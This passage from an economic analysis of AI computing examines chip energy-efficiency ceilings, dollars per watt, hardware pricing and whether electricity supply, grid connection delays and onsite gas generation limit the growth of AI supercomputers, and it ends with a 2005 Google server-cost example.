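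Ho and colleagues estimated a more realistic ceiling on the energy efficiency of conventional chips by adding the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires. For each input, they used a range of values for a chip designed purely for efficiency and doing 4-bit arithmetic.

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3×10^-20 J | 10^-18 J |
| Transistors switched per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
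| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Capacitance per centimeter | 0.2 pF | 2 pF |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

They then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and computed the total each time. The geometric mean was 4.7×10^15 4-bit FLOP per joule. At the middle of the ranges, wires limit efficiency about four times as much as transistors do.

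To compare this with existing chips, Ho and colleagues assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit FLOP then takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, and the ceiling becomes 2.9×10^14 FLOP per joule. The H100 reaches 1.4×10^12, so there was room for about a 200-fold improvement. The uncertainty is large, and Ho and colleagues give a range of 50 to 1,000 times in their summary.

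According to SemiAnalysis's figures, Rubin has already used 2.7× of that room for improvement. The table shows how many years after 2026 the rest would run out at different rates of improvement.

| Total room above the H100 | 1.26× a year | 1.34× a year | 1.40× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50× | 13 years | 10 years | 9 years |
| 207× | 19 years | 15 years | 13 years |
| 1,000× | 26 years | 20 years | 18 years |

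In the central case, the trend ends around 2041. This assumes that Rubin's 8-bit gains carry over to 16-bit arithmetic, that the rest of the site keeps taking the same share of power, and that progress continues at full speed until it reaches the ceiling. The last assumption is the least plausible, because gains would probably get smaller well before then, as the roadmap figures for transistors suggest.

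Existing chips do only about four times as many operations per joule at 4 bits as at 16, while Ho and colleagues assume 16 times as many. That leaves about four times as much room for improvement in 4-bit operations, which adds almost five years at 1.34× per year. But Ho and colleagues counted mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. A real chip also has to fetch data from memory, so its efficiency ceiling is lower.

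Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) is more pessimistic and describes conventional chips as fast approaching practical limits. It discusses an alternative, reversible computing, in which circuits recover most of the energy stored in their transistors and wires instead of losing it as heat. Ho and colleagues left reversible computing out of their estimate, along with analog chips and chips that compute inside memory. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that energy efficiency could improve about a million-fold if chips approach Landauer's limit, and more with reversible computing. Its figure of about 100× for conventional chips is based on the estimate by Ho and colleagues, so it is not independent support for that estimate.

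A ceiling on FLOP per joule also sets a minimum cost per FLOP, because electricity still costs money however cheap the hardware becomes. In the H100 example above, 10^18 FLOP cost about 97 cents, including 6.7 cents for electricity. With chips 207 times as efficient and everything else unchanged, the electricity would cost 0.03 cents. The other 90 cents would have to fall about 2,800-fold before electricity made up half the total.

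## Dollars per watt, the ratio that links the two measures

Dollars per watt, the money spent on a computing system divided by the power it draws, converts energy efficiency into price-performance:

FLOP/s per dollar = (FLOP/s per watt) ÷ (dollars per watt)

Colossus, at $7 billion and 300 MW, cost $23 per watt. Dividing its 6.7×10^11 FLOP/s per watt by 23 gives the 2.9×10^10 FLOP/s per dollar calculated earlier.

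Yearly growth factors divide in the same way:

Growth in price-performance = growth in energy efficiency ÷ growth in dollars per watt

For small changes, dividing the growth factors gives close to the same result as subtracting the percentages. If energy efficiency improves by 34% a year and dollars per watt rise by 10%, price-performance improves by 1.34 / 1.10 = 1.22×, or 22%. Subtraction would give 24%.

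If dollars per watt stay flat, price-performance and energy efficiency grow at the same rate, and so do spending and power. A forecaster who expects hardware budgets to double every year must also expect power to double. She can still disagree with someone who forecasts in watts, but only about whether money or power runs out first. Pilz and colleagues extrapolate to a leading machine in 2030 that has $200 billion of hardware and draws 9 GW, which is $22 per watt, about the same as Colossus. They consider the spending feasible because companies have announced plans on that scale, but they doubt that one site could get as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce.

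If dollars per watt change, spending and power grow at different rates. The table shows what happens over five years if hardware budgets double every year and energy efficiency improves 1.34× a year.

| Growth in dollars per watt | Growth in price-performance | Power after five years | Speed after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95× a year | 1.41× a year | 41× | 179× |
| 1.00× a year | 1.34× a year | 32× | 138× |
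| 1.15× a year | 1.17× a year | 16× | 69× |

A forecaster who assumes that power doubles every year gets 138× in all three cases, and only the cost of the machine changes. The two forecasters in the earlier example, who expected price-performance to grow 1.4× a year and energy efficiency 1.3×, assumed that dollars per watt fall 7% a year. Their machines differ in size by a factor of four, but both cost about $17 per watt.

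### Cost and power of AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025

Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5× a year, their hardware cost 1.92× and their power 1.95×. Dollars per watt therefore fell by about 1.5% a year, or about 9% over six years. Rounding the rates to 1.9× and 2.0× would exaggerate the fall to 5% a year. The costs are in 2025 dollars, so without the inflation adjustment, dollars per watt may have risen slightly.

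Rounding also explains part of a mismatch in the efficiency figures. Annual growth of 2.5× in speed and 2.0× in power implies that FLOP/s per watt grew 1.25× a year, but Pilz and colleagues report 1.34×. The more precise rates, 2.54× and 1.95×, give 1.30×. The rest of the gap probably arises because they fitted each trend separately and some machines lack data. For example, their table lists a speed but no power or cost for Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese machine that was the fastest in 2021, so that machine can affect the speed trend but not the efficiency trend.

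Price-performance shows a gap of the same size as efficiency does. Dividing 2.54 by 1.92 gives 1.32×, while the fitted rate is 1.36×. The two gaps cancel when efficiency is divided by price-performance, so the fitted rates also imply that dollars per watt fell by about 1.5% a year (0.985×).

The data are consistent with a modest trend in either direction. If the errors in those two fitted rates were independent, the 90% interval for growth in dollars per watt would be about 0.91× to 1.07× a year. For company-owned machines alone, cost grew 2.06× a year and power 2.16×, which suggests that dollars per watt fell about 5% a year.

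Most of the figures behind the trend in dollars per watt are estimates. Pilz and colleagues calculated the power of 85% of the machines from the chips' ratings. They estimated most costs from chip prices, multiplying by 1.64 for the server and 1.23 for the network, then subtracting 15% for bulk discounts. The trend is therefore mostly a trend in chip prices per rated watt. If buyers spent more on networking over the years, or got smaller discounts, the estimates would not reflect the change.

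The price of a chip is also uncertain. If we use Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 for an H100 and treat all of Colossus's chips as H100s, the same formula gives a hardware cost of $8.9 billion, or $30 per watt instead of $23.

Summit in 2019 and Frontier in 2022, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, cost about $15 per watt. Colossus and a cluster that Meta built in 2024 cost about $23, and a planned Oracle cluster of Blackwell chips in Epoch AI's database comes to $25. Companies have historically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much for chips as national laboratories, so most or all of the rise from $15 to $23 could come from the change of buyer. Frontier's cost is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's web page gives $200 million and the paper gives $600 million.

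### Cost per gigawatt since 2023

The dataset of Pilz and colleagues ends in early 2025, when Hopper chips still dominated. Evidence on their successors, Blackwell and Rubin, comes mainly from sellers and financial analysts, who usually quote figures in billions of dollars per gigawatt, which is the same as dollars per watt.

In NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (November 2025), chief executive Jensen Huang said that NVIDIA receives $20–25 billion of the cost of a gigawatt with Hopper, about $30 billion with Blackwell, and probably more with Rubin. These amounts cover what NVIDIA sells, including chips and networking equipment, but not the building or other companies' equipment.

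Huang gives much higher figures for a whole site. SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's GTC Taipei 2026 keynote* (2026) reports that he put the cost at $50–60 billion per gigawatt and expected it to reach $80–100 billion soon. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the brokerage Bernstein estimated only $35 billion, starting from a rack of 72 GB200 chips that cost $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. At $35 billion per gigawatt, that rack cost implies about 5,900 racks, with $20 billion of computing hardware.

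Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW data center supports a figure near Bernstein's. In the model, everything except the building and electricity costs $6.3 million per MW per year. Dividing that by the capital recovery factor of 0.24 gives a purchase price of roughly $26 billion per gigawatt. Adding a building at CRA's $12 million per MW brings the total to about $38 billion.

Patel's firm SemiAnalysis estimates capital cost at $37.4 per watt for the GB300, a later Blackwell chip, and $38.1 for Rubin, as of May 2026 (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026, *AI Value Capture*). *AI Value Capture* discusses these figures together with server prices, so they probably leave out the cost of the building.

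| Hardware | Dollars per watt | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (Colossus) | 23 | Computing hardware | Pilz and colleagues |
| Hopper | 20–25 | NVIDIA's products | NVIDIA |
| Blackwell | About 30 | NVIDIA's products | NVIDIA |
| Blackwell (GB200) | About 20 | Computing hardware | Bernstein, from Investing.com |
| Blackwell (GB200) | About 26 | Servers and networking, per watt of IT power | Calculated from Epoch AI |
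| Blackwell (GB300) | 37.4 | Probably servers and networking | Nishball and colleagues |
| Rubin | 38.1 | Probably servers and networking | Nishball and colleagues |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 35 | Whole site | Bernstein, from Investing.com |
| Current sites, June 2026 | 50–60 | Whole site | SiliconANGLE |
| Future sites | 80–100 | Whole site | SiliconANGLE |

Estimates for Blackwell hardware alone range from $20 to $37 per watt. The difference between one source's Hopper figure and another's Rubin figure would therefore mostly reflect differences in accounting, so only comparisons within a single source are of much use for judging the trend.

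NVIDIA's figures rise by 20% to 50% from Hopper to Blackwell, or 10% to 22% a year if the generations are two years apart. The figures from Nishball and colleagues rise by only 2% from the GB300 to Rubin. NVIDIA put the cost of a whole site at $50–60 billion in August 2025, and Huang's figure in June 2026 was the same. The $80–100 billion is a prediction from a company that would receive much of the money.

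NVIDIA's figures rose partly because it supplies more of the equipment. Huang said in the same answer that "our part of the Data Center increases" with each generation. Grace Blackwell systems, for instance, include NVIDIA's own general-purpose processors, which a buyer of Hopper servers would often have bought from Intel or AMD. Buying those processors from NVIDIA instead raises its share of the spending per gigawatt without raising the total.

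Other data suggest that dollars per watt were flat or falling from Hopper to Blackwell. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a GB300's total cost of ownership is about 70% higher than an H100's. The GB300's rated power is twice as high, at 1,400 watts, so it costs less per watt of chip power. With the rest of the computing equipment included, using the earlier multipliers, power is about 2.4 kilowatts per GB300 and 1.4 per H100. That is also about 70% higher, so the cost per watt of IT power is about the same.

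In Epoch AI's newer price-performance series, performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold from 2023 as buyers moved from Hopper to Blackwell. Speed per watt rose only 47% between those generations, based on SemiAnalysis's figures. Dividing 1.47 by 2.5 implies that chip prices per rated watt fell by about 40%. This probably overstates the fall, since Epoch's series also includes Google's cheaper chips.

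There is no clear break in hardware dollars per watt up to mid-2026. Whole sites may have become more expensive per watt, but the main evidence for this is Huang's own figures.

### Scarce power and the price of chips

Dollars per watt could also depend on how much power buyers can get. Suppose a company has a 1 GW site, cannot get more power for several years, and can sell all the computing it produces at a profit. A chip that does more work per watt would earn the company more from the same site, so it should be willing to pay more for that chip. If no competitor offers an equally efficient chip, the seller can charge a higher price, and dollars per watt rise with efficiency.

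Huang has argued something close to this. He told investors in November 2025 that a customer with a gigawatt of power still has only a gigawatt, so performance per watt translates directly into revenue. In his 2026 speech he added that every token, the small unit of text a language model produces, is now profitable. NVIDIA made the same case in promotional material for its 2026 conference. These are sales arguments for why a customer should pay more for efficient chips, and they don't show that customers do pay more because power is scarce.

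An example with invented numbers shows how much the shortage could add to the price. A company's existing chips cost $8 per watt per year, including the building and electricity, and bring in $12. A new chip does twice as much work per watt, so it would bring in $24.

- **Power is plentiful.** The company can get the same $24 from two watts of old chips, which cost $16. It will pay at most $16 a year for a watt of new chips, building and electricity included.
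- **Power is fixed.** The company must choose between a watt of old chips, with a profit of $4, and a watt of new ones. It will pay up to $20 a year for the new ones.

The shortage adds $4, which is the profit the company would make from one more watt of its old chips. But even without a shortage, a seller with enough market power could raise the price per watt from $8 to $16. A rise in dollars per watt is therefore weak evidence that power is scarce. It would be stronger evidence if buyers paid more per FLOP for an efficient chip than for an older one, as the company does at any price above $16 per watt.

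Rubin's performance per watt is more than double the GB300's, but its cost per watt is only 2% higher, so buyers get most of the gain. Nishball and colleagues estimate that an owner needs to charge about $4.92 an hour for each Rubin chip to earn the usual return. They compare this with $12.25, the hourly price if customers paid the same per unit of 8-bit speed as they do for a GB300.

Nishball and colleagues treat $12.25 as a ceiling because a customer facing a higher price could use more GB300s instead. This assumes plentiful power, since the extra GB300s would need more than twice as much power. An owner who couldn't get the power might pay even more for Rubin. In May 2026, NVIDIA was charging far less than either limit.

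NVIDIA's low price doesn't prove that buyers had enough power. Nishball and colleagues attribute it to restraint, suggesting that NVIDIA wants to avoid antitrust attention and keep customers from switching to other chips. They also call flat dollars per watt unusual, because in their data capital cost per watt typically rises with each generation of NVIDIA, AMD and custom chips. They say vendors can charge more for a system when it does more work per watt, and they see room for NVIDIA to raise server prices by about 40% while still improving cost per FLOP faster than the past trend.

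Prices per watt also rose long before AI companies had trouble finding electricity. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the 10% yearly rise goes back to the mid-2000s, so scarce power can't explain the rise over most of that period.

Several other causes could raise dollars per watt without any shortage of power:

- **Memory prices.** Nishball and colleagues report that memory prices rose sixfold in a year. They estimate that NVIDIA paid about $8 per gigabyte in early 2026 for the memory modules in Rubin systems and expect the price to pass $13 by the end of the year. At the 60% margin they consider reasonable for NVIDIA, its customers would pay $20 and then more than $32.
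- **Shortages of chips.** They also expect demand for TSMC's most advanced production lines to exceed capacity in the second half of 2026. If chips are scarce, sellers can charge more for fast chips even when buyers have spare power.
- **Market power.** Bernstein's analysts cited comments from Broadcom and AMD that put their potential sales at $15–20 billion per gigawatt, well below NVIDIA's $30 billion. Their customers face the same power shortages, so the gap must come from something else, such as NVIDIA's stronger position or the larger part of the system that it sells.
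- **Denser racks.** In Blackwell systems, more of the computing equipment's power goes to the chips. With the multipliers quoted earlier, this would raise hardware cost per watt of IT power by 4% to 16% even if the chip price per rated watt stayed the same. Liquid cooling adds 7–10% to the cost of the building, or about $1 per watt.

Rental prices don't separate these explanations. One-year H100 contracts rose 40% from their low in October 2025, but a rented H100 comes with a building and a power connection, so a shortage of either power or chips would raise the rent. A better test would compare the purchase prices of two chips with the same speed and memory but different power draw. A buyer with plenty of power would pay extra for the efficient chip only to save on electricity and buildings. If the price gap were much larger than those savings, scarce power would be a likely reason.

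A 40% increase in Rubin's price would raise its hardware cost from about $38 to $53 per watt and cut any forecast based on a fixed hardware budget by 29%. A forecast based on watts would not change, as long as companies could still afford to fill their sites.

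## When a limit binds: price, quantity and delay

A forecast in watts assumes that power is what limits computing. Economists call a constraint binding if loosening it slightly would let whoever faces it do more. If a company has a 1 GW grid connection but only enough money to fill half of it with chips, power isn't a binding constraint, because a larger connection wouldn't let the company do more computing. The shadow price of a resource is what one more unit of it would be worth to its user. For this company the shadow price of power is zero, even though it pays for every kilowatt-hour it uses.

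### Two chips and two limits

Suppose a company can buy two kinds of chip, and that chips are its only expense, with electricity free. Chip A does 1 unit of computing, draws 1 kW and costs $30,000. Chip B does 2 units, draws 1.5 kW and costs $75,000. Chip A costs less per unit of computing ($30,000 against $37,500), but chip B does more computing per kW (1.33 units against 1). The best purchase depends on the company's budget and its power supply.

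| Budget | Power | Units with only A | Units with only B | Best purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 2 GW | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | Only A |
| $30 billion | 0.5 GW | 500,000 | 667,000 | Only B |
| $20 billion | 0.5 GW | 500,000 | 533,000 | A mix, 583,000 units |

If the company has $30 billion and 2 GW, money is the binding limit. A million A chips use up the budget and leave half the power idle, so another kilowatt is worth nothing to it. If it has the same budget but only 0.5 GW, power is the binding limit. It fills its site with 333,000 B chips and has $5 billion left that it can't use.

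With $20 billion and 0.5 GW, both limits bind. If a and b are the numbers of each chip, the company uses everything it has when:

a + 1.5b = 500,000 (kilowatts)

30,000a + 75,000b = 20 billion (dollars)

Dividing the second equation by 30,000 gives a + 2.5b = 666,667. Subtracting the first leaves b = 166,667, so a = 250,000, and the total is about 583,000 units.

Suppose the company gets another kilowatt. It can swap one B chip for 2.5 A chips, which cost the same $75,000, draw 1 kW more and do half a unit more computing. Without the extra kilowatt, the company would have to spend more for the same gain. Swapping three A chips for two B chips keeps power at 3 kW and adds one unit of computing for an extra $60,000, so half a unit costs $30,000, which is the shadow price of a kilowatt.

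With a $20 billion budget, the $30,000 shadow price applies only from 400 MW to 667 MW. Above 667 MW, the company can power all the A chips it can afford, so the shadow price drops to zero. Below 400 MW, it has money left over even if it buys only B chips, so what it would pay for another kilowatt depends on what it can earn from the computing.

If generators are for sale at $2,000 per kW, the company can buy 156 MW of them for about $313 million, under 2% of its budget, and spend the rest on A chips. It ends up with 656,000 units instead of 583,000. Power now adds little to the price of each chip, so a shadow price of $30,000 can last only if the company can't get generators, or can't get them soon enough.

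### Expensive power and missing power

The claims that electricity is a large cost and that companies can't get power in time can each be true without the other. In the two-chip example, electricity is free, but one more kilowatt is worth as much as a chip.

The first claim is about price. If electricity is expensive but plentiful, a developer can buy as much as it will pay for, and a forecaster only has to raise the cost per FLOP. The second is about quantity, which caps the size of the machine whatever the developer's budget. A quantity limit can have the same effect as a very high price. The $30,000 per kW in the example, spread over five years at a 7% discount rate, is about $7,300 a year. A kilowatt of IT equipment uses about 7,100 kWh a year including cooling, so the shortage has the same effect as electricity at about $1 per kWh, 12 times the average industrial price in Epoch AI's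 model.

A recent auction shows that a power shortage can be severe while the price stays small for AI companies. PJM, the operator of the largest US grid, uses auctions to pay power plants to be available in a later year. *The sprint* (2026), from Rabobank's research arm, RaboResearch, describes the December 2025 auction for 2027–28. The price hit the regulator's cap of $333 per megawatt per day, up from $29 two years earlier, and PJM still fell 6.6 GW short of its target. PJM estimated that the price would have been about $530 without the cap. That is still only $193,000 a year per megawatt, about 2% of the annual cost of owning a megawatt of AI data center. AI companies could easily have paid it, but few new power plants could have opened by 2027 in response.

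Most developers can get grid power eventually, so the quantity limit usually takes the form of a delay. This delay, called time to power, runs from the decision to build a site until the site has electricity. RaboResearch estimates that building a data center takes 12 to 24 months and connecting it to the grid takes 36 to 84. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market.

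European operators seem to worry more about the delay than the price. TechRadar's *European data center builders could be waiting six years to get connected* reports a survey in which 49% named connection time as a consideration in choosing a site and 22% named electricity costs. The average wait for a site above 100 MW was 6.1 years. AVK, which commissioned the survey, sells power equipment and so has an interest in long waits, but its figures are consistent with the American ones.

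A long wait for power causes a shortage only if buyers didn't foresee their needs. The large data centers that opened in 2024 and 2025 secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), a study from Patel's firm SemiAnalysis. Their developers also waited, but they had joined the queue early enough that the wait didn't matter.

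### From a small energy share to "power can't bind"

Some people conclude from electricity's small share of the cost, about 7%, that power can't limit AI. Spelled out, the argument has these steps:

1. Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing.
2. Buyers will therefore pay far more for power if they have to.
3. If buyers offer enough, suppliers will deliver the power when buyers want it.
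4. So power can't limit how much computing companies do.

The figures support both the claim about the cost and the claim that buyers will pay more. Patel says generating capacity could cost as much as $3,500 per kW, against about $1,500 for an efficient gas plant, and still raise the cost of running a GPU by only a few cents an hour. An H100 and its share of the site need about 1.6 kW, so the extra $2,000 per kW comes to about $3,200, or 5 cents an hour if the owner writes it off at the same rate as the building.

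The argument is weakest where it assumes that suppliers will deliver on time. A higher price can't shorten a three-year factory backlog to three months, except by letting one buyer outbid another for equipment that already exists. Because power is a small share of the cost of AI compute, AI companies would barely cut back if its price doubled. This makes a short-run shortage worse, since in most markets shortages ease partly because higher prices lead buyers to use less. Nearly all the adjustment has to come from new supply, and until it arrives AI companies will bid against one another for what there is.

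Besides the cost share, Patel bases his case for abundant power on supply, which he thinks is much broader than people assume. Only three companies make the largest gas turbines, but his firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas generators, including makers of ship engines, and he expects several technologies to supply tens of gigawatts each by 2030. He also argues that about 20% of US grid capacity sits idle except for a few hours a year, when demand peaks. If batteries or rarely used plants covered those hours, data centers could use that capacity, some 200 GW, the rest of the year, though he grants that the regulation would be hard. His argument needs this sort of evidence, and what he gives is mostly about the end of the decade.

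### From a long queue to "power must bind"

The opposite argument starts from the queue for grid connections:

1. Companies have asked for far more power than grids can connect soon.
2. Their requests stand for data centers that they would really build.
3. They have no other source of power.
4. Nothing else would hold them back if they had the power.
5. So power limits AI computing.

The queue for power is long. Pandey and colleagues estimate that companies have asked US utilities and grid operators for about 1,000 GW, more than the country's peak demand of roughly 760 GW. In Texas, requests from large new customers rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 474 GW in June 2026 (McEntush, 2026, *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait*).

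Totals this large are a reason to doubt that all the requested power will be used. Filing a request costs little compared with building a data center, and McEntush describes developers who submit the same project at several sites, often without a customer. In mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had 35 GW of requests, and the developers behind 68% of them did not control the land. Speculative requests also slow down the serious ones, which gives developers a reason to file more.

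Serious projects wait too. In late 2025 AEP Ohio gave a much lower figure of 13 GW for new data center demand in its area, and told PJM that it couldn't reliably serve any of it until the last quarter of 2031. The date a utility offers to a developer with land, money and a customer is good evidence of a shortage, even though the length of a queue is a poor measure of the power that companies would use.

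Another common figure for the wait, about five years, comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and measures the time from a new power plant's connection request to its first commercial output. Data centers wait in a different queue, so slow plant connections affect them only indirectly, by limiting the supply of electricity on the grid.

The main dispute is whether companies have another source of power, and both sides cite xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Instead of waiting for the grid, xAI rented truck-mounted gas turbines and had 100,000 GPUs running in four months. CSIS takes this as proof that electricity is the binding constraint, since xAI accepted much higher fuel and equipment costs to avoid the delay. But xAI did get its power. The episode shows that AI companies value time highly, and that one of them could get a few hundred megawatts without waiting for the grid by paying more.

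The argument also depends on the companies having chips, staff and money ready to use the power. CSIS claims that the largest cloud companies can't get enough electricity for chips they already own. That would be strong evidence if it held generally, but checking that requires records of the build-out.

### The price of avoiding the queue

If a company can generate its own electricity, power limits it only through the cost of that electricity and the wait for equipment. Pandey and colleagues give costs and lead times for the main kinds of gas generator as of December 2025. RaboResearch's figures, from May 2026, cover the fastest fuel cell deliveries and the combined-cycle plant, which uses a gas turbine's exhaust heat to drive a steam turbine.

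| Onsite source | Cost per kW | Time from order |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial gas turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months |
| Adapted jet engines (aeroderivative turbines) | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months, some in 12 |
| Piston engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | As little as 90 days |
| Combined-cycle plants | $2,300–2,500 | 36–84 months |

At $1,500 to $2,000 per kW, generators for a 400 MW site cost $0.6 to $0.8 billion. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud, which rents out computing, brings in revenue of $10 to $12 billion per gigawatt a year. Opening the site six months early would bring in 0.4 GW × 0.5 years × $10–12 billion, or $2.0 to $2.4 billion, about three times what the generators cost.

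Published contracts support the revenue figure. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* (2026) calculates that Microsoft is paying the cloud company IREN $9.7 million a year per megawatt, and that another cloud company, Nebius, reported $20 to $25 million for four recent deals. So the $10 to $12 million figure looks like the low end.

Revenue overstates the value of starting early, though. In Epoch AI's model, a megawatt costs $8.5 million a year, including investors' expected return, which leaves $1.5 to $3.5 million of the revenue. Over six months at 400 MW, that comes to $0.3 to $0.7 billion, less than the generators cost in most cases. This figure applies to a company that can put off buying chips until the power is ready. A company that already has its chips keeps paying for them, so the delay costs it nearly all of the $2.0 to $2.4 billion, because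 the only large saving is the electricity bill. Rhodium Group's *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (2026) makes the same point about chips, which are worth far more than the power equipment delaying their use.

Developers also need more generating capacity than the site's computing equipment uses. At a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, 2.3 GW of engines will supply 1.4 GW of IT equipment. Most of the difference covers cooling on the hottest days, and 10% to 17% is for spare engines to cover failures and servicing. At the same ratio, 400 MW of IT power needs about 660 MW of engines, which cost $1.1 to $1.3 billion. Some companies skip the spares. Pandey and colleagues note that training runs already have to cope with frequent hardware failures, so a site that only trains models can tolerate a less reliable supply until the grid connection arrives.

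A company that bought those engines, ran them for six months and then scrapped them would lose money if it could have delayed its chips, and make money if it couldn't. In practice few would scrap them, because the engines can replace the diesel generators the site would have needed for backup, or move to another site. Most grid waits are also longer than six months. With a surplus of $0.6 to $1.4 billion a year at 400 MW, the engines would pay for themselves in roughly ten months to two years, even if they were worth nothing afterwards.

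The running costs matter less. RaboResearch estimates that onsite gas power costs $100 to $165 per MWh, including the equipment, against $90 to $95 from the grid. The difference is at most $75 per MWh, or about $0.5 million a year for each megawatt of IT power, which would take a third of the surplus at the low end of the revenue range. The estimate spreads the equipment's cost over ten years, so it applies only if the generators are used for that long. Fuel accounts for $32 to $40 of each MWh at the gas prices that RaboResearch assumes. If the gas price doubled, computing would cost about 3% more. Modo Energy puts the whole premium for onsite power at 2% to 6% of revenue.

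### Permits, factories and other buyers

The calculations so far assume that developers can get generators on time. A developer who orders today usually waits one to three years, so onsite generation helps sites due within the next year mainly if their developers ordered early, can rent generators, or will pay for fuel cells. Permits add to the wait, and an air pollution permit can take a year or more even in Texas. Pandey and colleagues report that permitting delayed one of the gigawatt-scale sites that Oracle is building for OpenAI. xAI put a later power plant across the state line in Mississippi because Tennessee couldn't approve one in time.

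Large turbines are the hardest to get. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reported in July that the US manufacturer was taking reservations for 2031 delivery. By December, its chief executive expected to be sold out through 2032 by the end of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. New contracts cost 10% to 20% more than a year earlier. That increase is modest for a six-year backlog, so GE Vernova is rationing turbines mostly by making buyers wait.

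Smaller machines have been easier to find. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues wrote in a June 2026 follow-up, *US Grid Constraints*, that companies had got around the turbine shortage far more easily than many had feared by turning to makers of engines and fuel cells.

One company can avoid the queue, but it may not be possible for all of them. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the yearly build-out of US data centers to grow from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030. The grid adds only about 15 GW a year of capacity that operators can count on at peak demand, and factories and other customers need some of it. They conclude that onsite generation will power well over half of new data centers from 2028, and that data centers will buy more than 50 GW of equipment a year by 2029. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy each plan to make about 30 GW of gas turbines a year by 2030, but for customers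 worldwide, so engines, fuel cells and new manufacturers would have to supply much of the data centers' equipment.

S&P Global Energy's forecast, which RaboResearch quotes, is far lower, at a total of 22 to 32 GW of onsite generation by 2030, about a quarter of new data center capacity. It discounts projects that lack permits, equipment orders or fuel contracts. That is sensible for the next two years but probably undercounts 2029 and 2030, because many projects for those years don't have contracts yet. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to people investing in the build-out, and its figures depend on demand for AI growing as fast as it expects. The latest counts favor faster growth. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, from a company that tracks these projects, reported in October 2026 that operating onsite capacity had nearly doubled since June and capacity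 under construction had roughly quadrupled, both from a small base.

If many companies avoided the queue, each would benefit less. Cloud companies can charge $10 million or more per megawatt because computing is scarce. Another 50 GW a year would lower those prices and reduce the revenue that justifies onsite power.

### Three years and ten years

Over the next year, companies can use only generators that they have already ordered, can rent or can buy from stock. Over three years, they can add engines and small turbines, and over ten, almost anything. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, gives a similar timeline, in which gas engines and turbines meet AI's demand for power in the next two to five years, and nuclear plants and long-distance transmission lines become feasible in five to ten. Manufacturers can also build more factories in that time. The industry has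 expanded quickly before; US companies installed over 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, according to CSIS.

Buyers can also plan further ahead over a ten-year period. Patel says that part of Google's 2026 spending went on deposits for turbines to be delivered in 2028 and 2029. A shortage in the next three years comes largely from demand that buyers didn't foresee three years ago, and nobody can fix that now, but buyers can still place orders for delivery in 2032.

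With enough time, power therefore turns from a quantity limit into a cost, and probably a low one. RaboResearch's *The marathon* (2026) estimates the cost of onsite power by how long the equipment runs. Engines, which arrive fastest, cost about $107 per MWh over five years, against $86 for average industrial power from the grid. Their cost falls to the $80s by the ninth year, then rises back to around $100 when they need rebuilding. A combined-cycle plant takes longer to arrive and costs $101 over five years, but only $55 over fifteen, which is less than the grid charges today.

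Whether the limit lifts within ten years depends partly on how willing manufacturers are to expand. GE shipped more than 60 GW of gas turbines in 2001 but under 10 GW a year from 2017 to 2022, and Pandey and colleagues think the memory of that fall explains why the big manufacturers have expanded so cautiously. They have some reason to be careful. Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards* notes that SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge in late 2026 after revising its supply plans for data center projects, including an Ohio site for which it had ordered nearly 8 GW of GE Vernova equipment. Politics could also keep the limit in place, since more money doesn't help a developer who can't get a permit. McEntush reports that Texas, long the easiest large state to build in, has frozen all new permits.

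Demand could also keep growing faster than supply. The power of the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.95× a year between 2019 and 2025. If that continued, the largest machine would need about 240 GW ten years after Colossus, nearly a third of today's peak US demand. At Colossus's $23 per watt, it would cost about $5.5 trillion, so its owner might run out of money before running out of power.

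## Earlier forecasts based on power, and how they turned out

Forecasters have based predictions on power for about two decades, so some of those predictions can now be checked against what happened. The earliest case here is about the electricity bill for Google's servers.

### Google's servers in 2005

In *The Price of Performance* (2005), Luiz André Barroso, who led the group that designed Google's computing platforms, compared the cost of running a server with the cost of buying it. Over three generations of those platforms, performance per dollar spent on servers had kept rising while performance per watt had stayed roughly flat, so power use had grown about as fast as performance.

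His example was a cheap server that cost $3,000 and drew 200 watts on average. Cooling and losses in power delivery doubled that to 400 watts. Over four years the server would use about 14,000 kWh, which at 9 cents per kWh costs about $1,260, or 42% of the purchase price.

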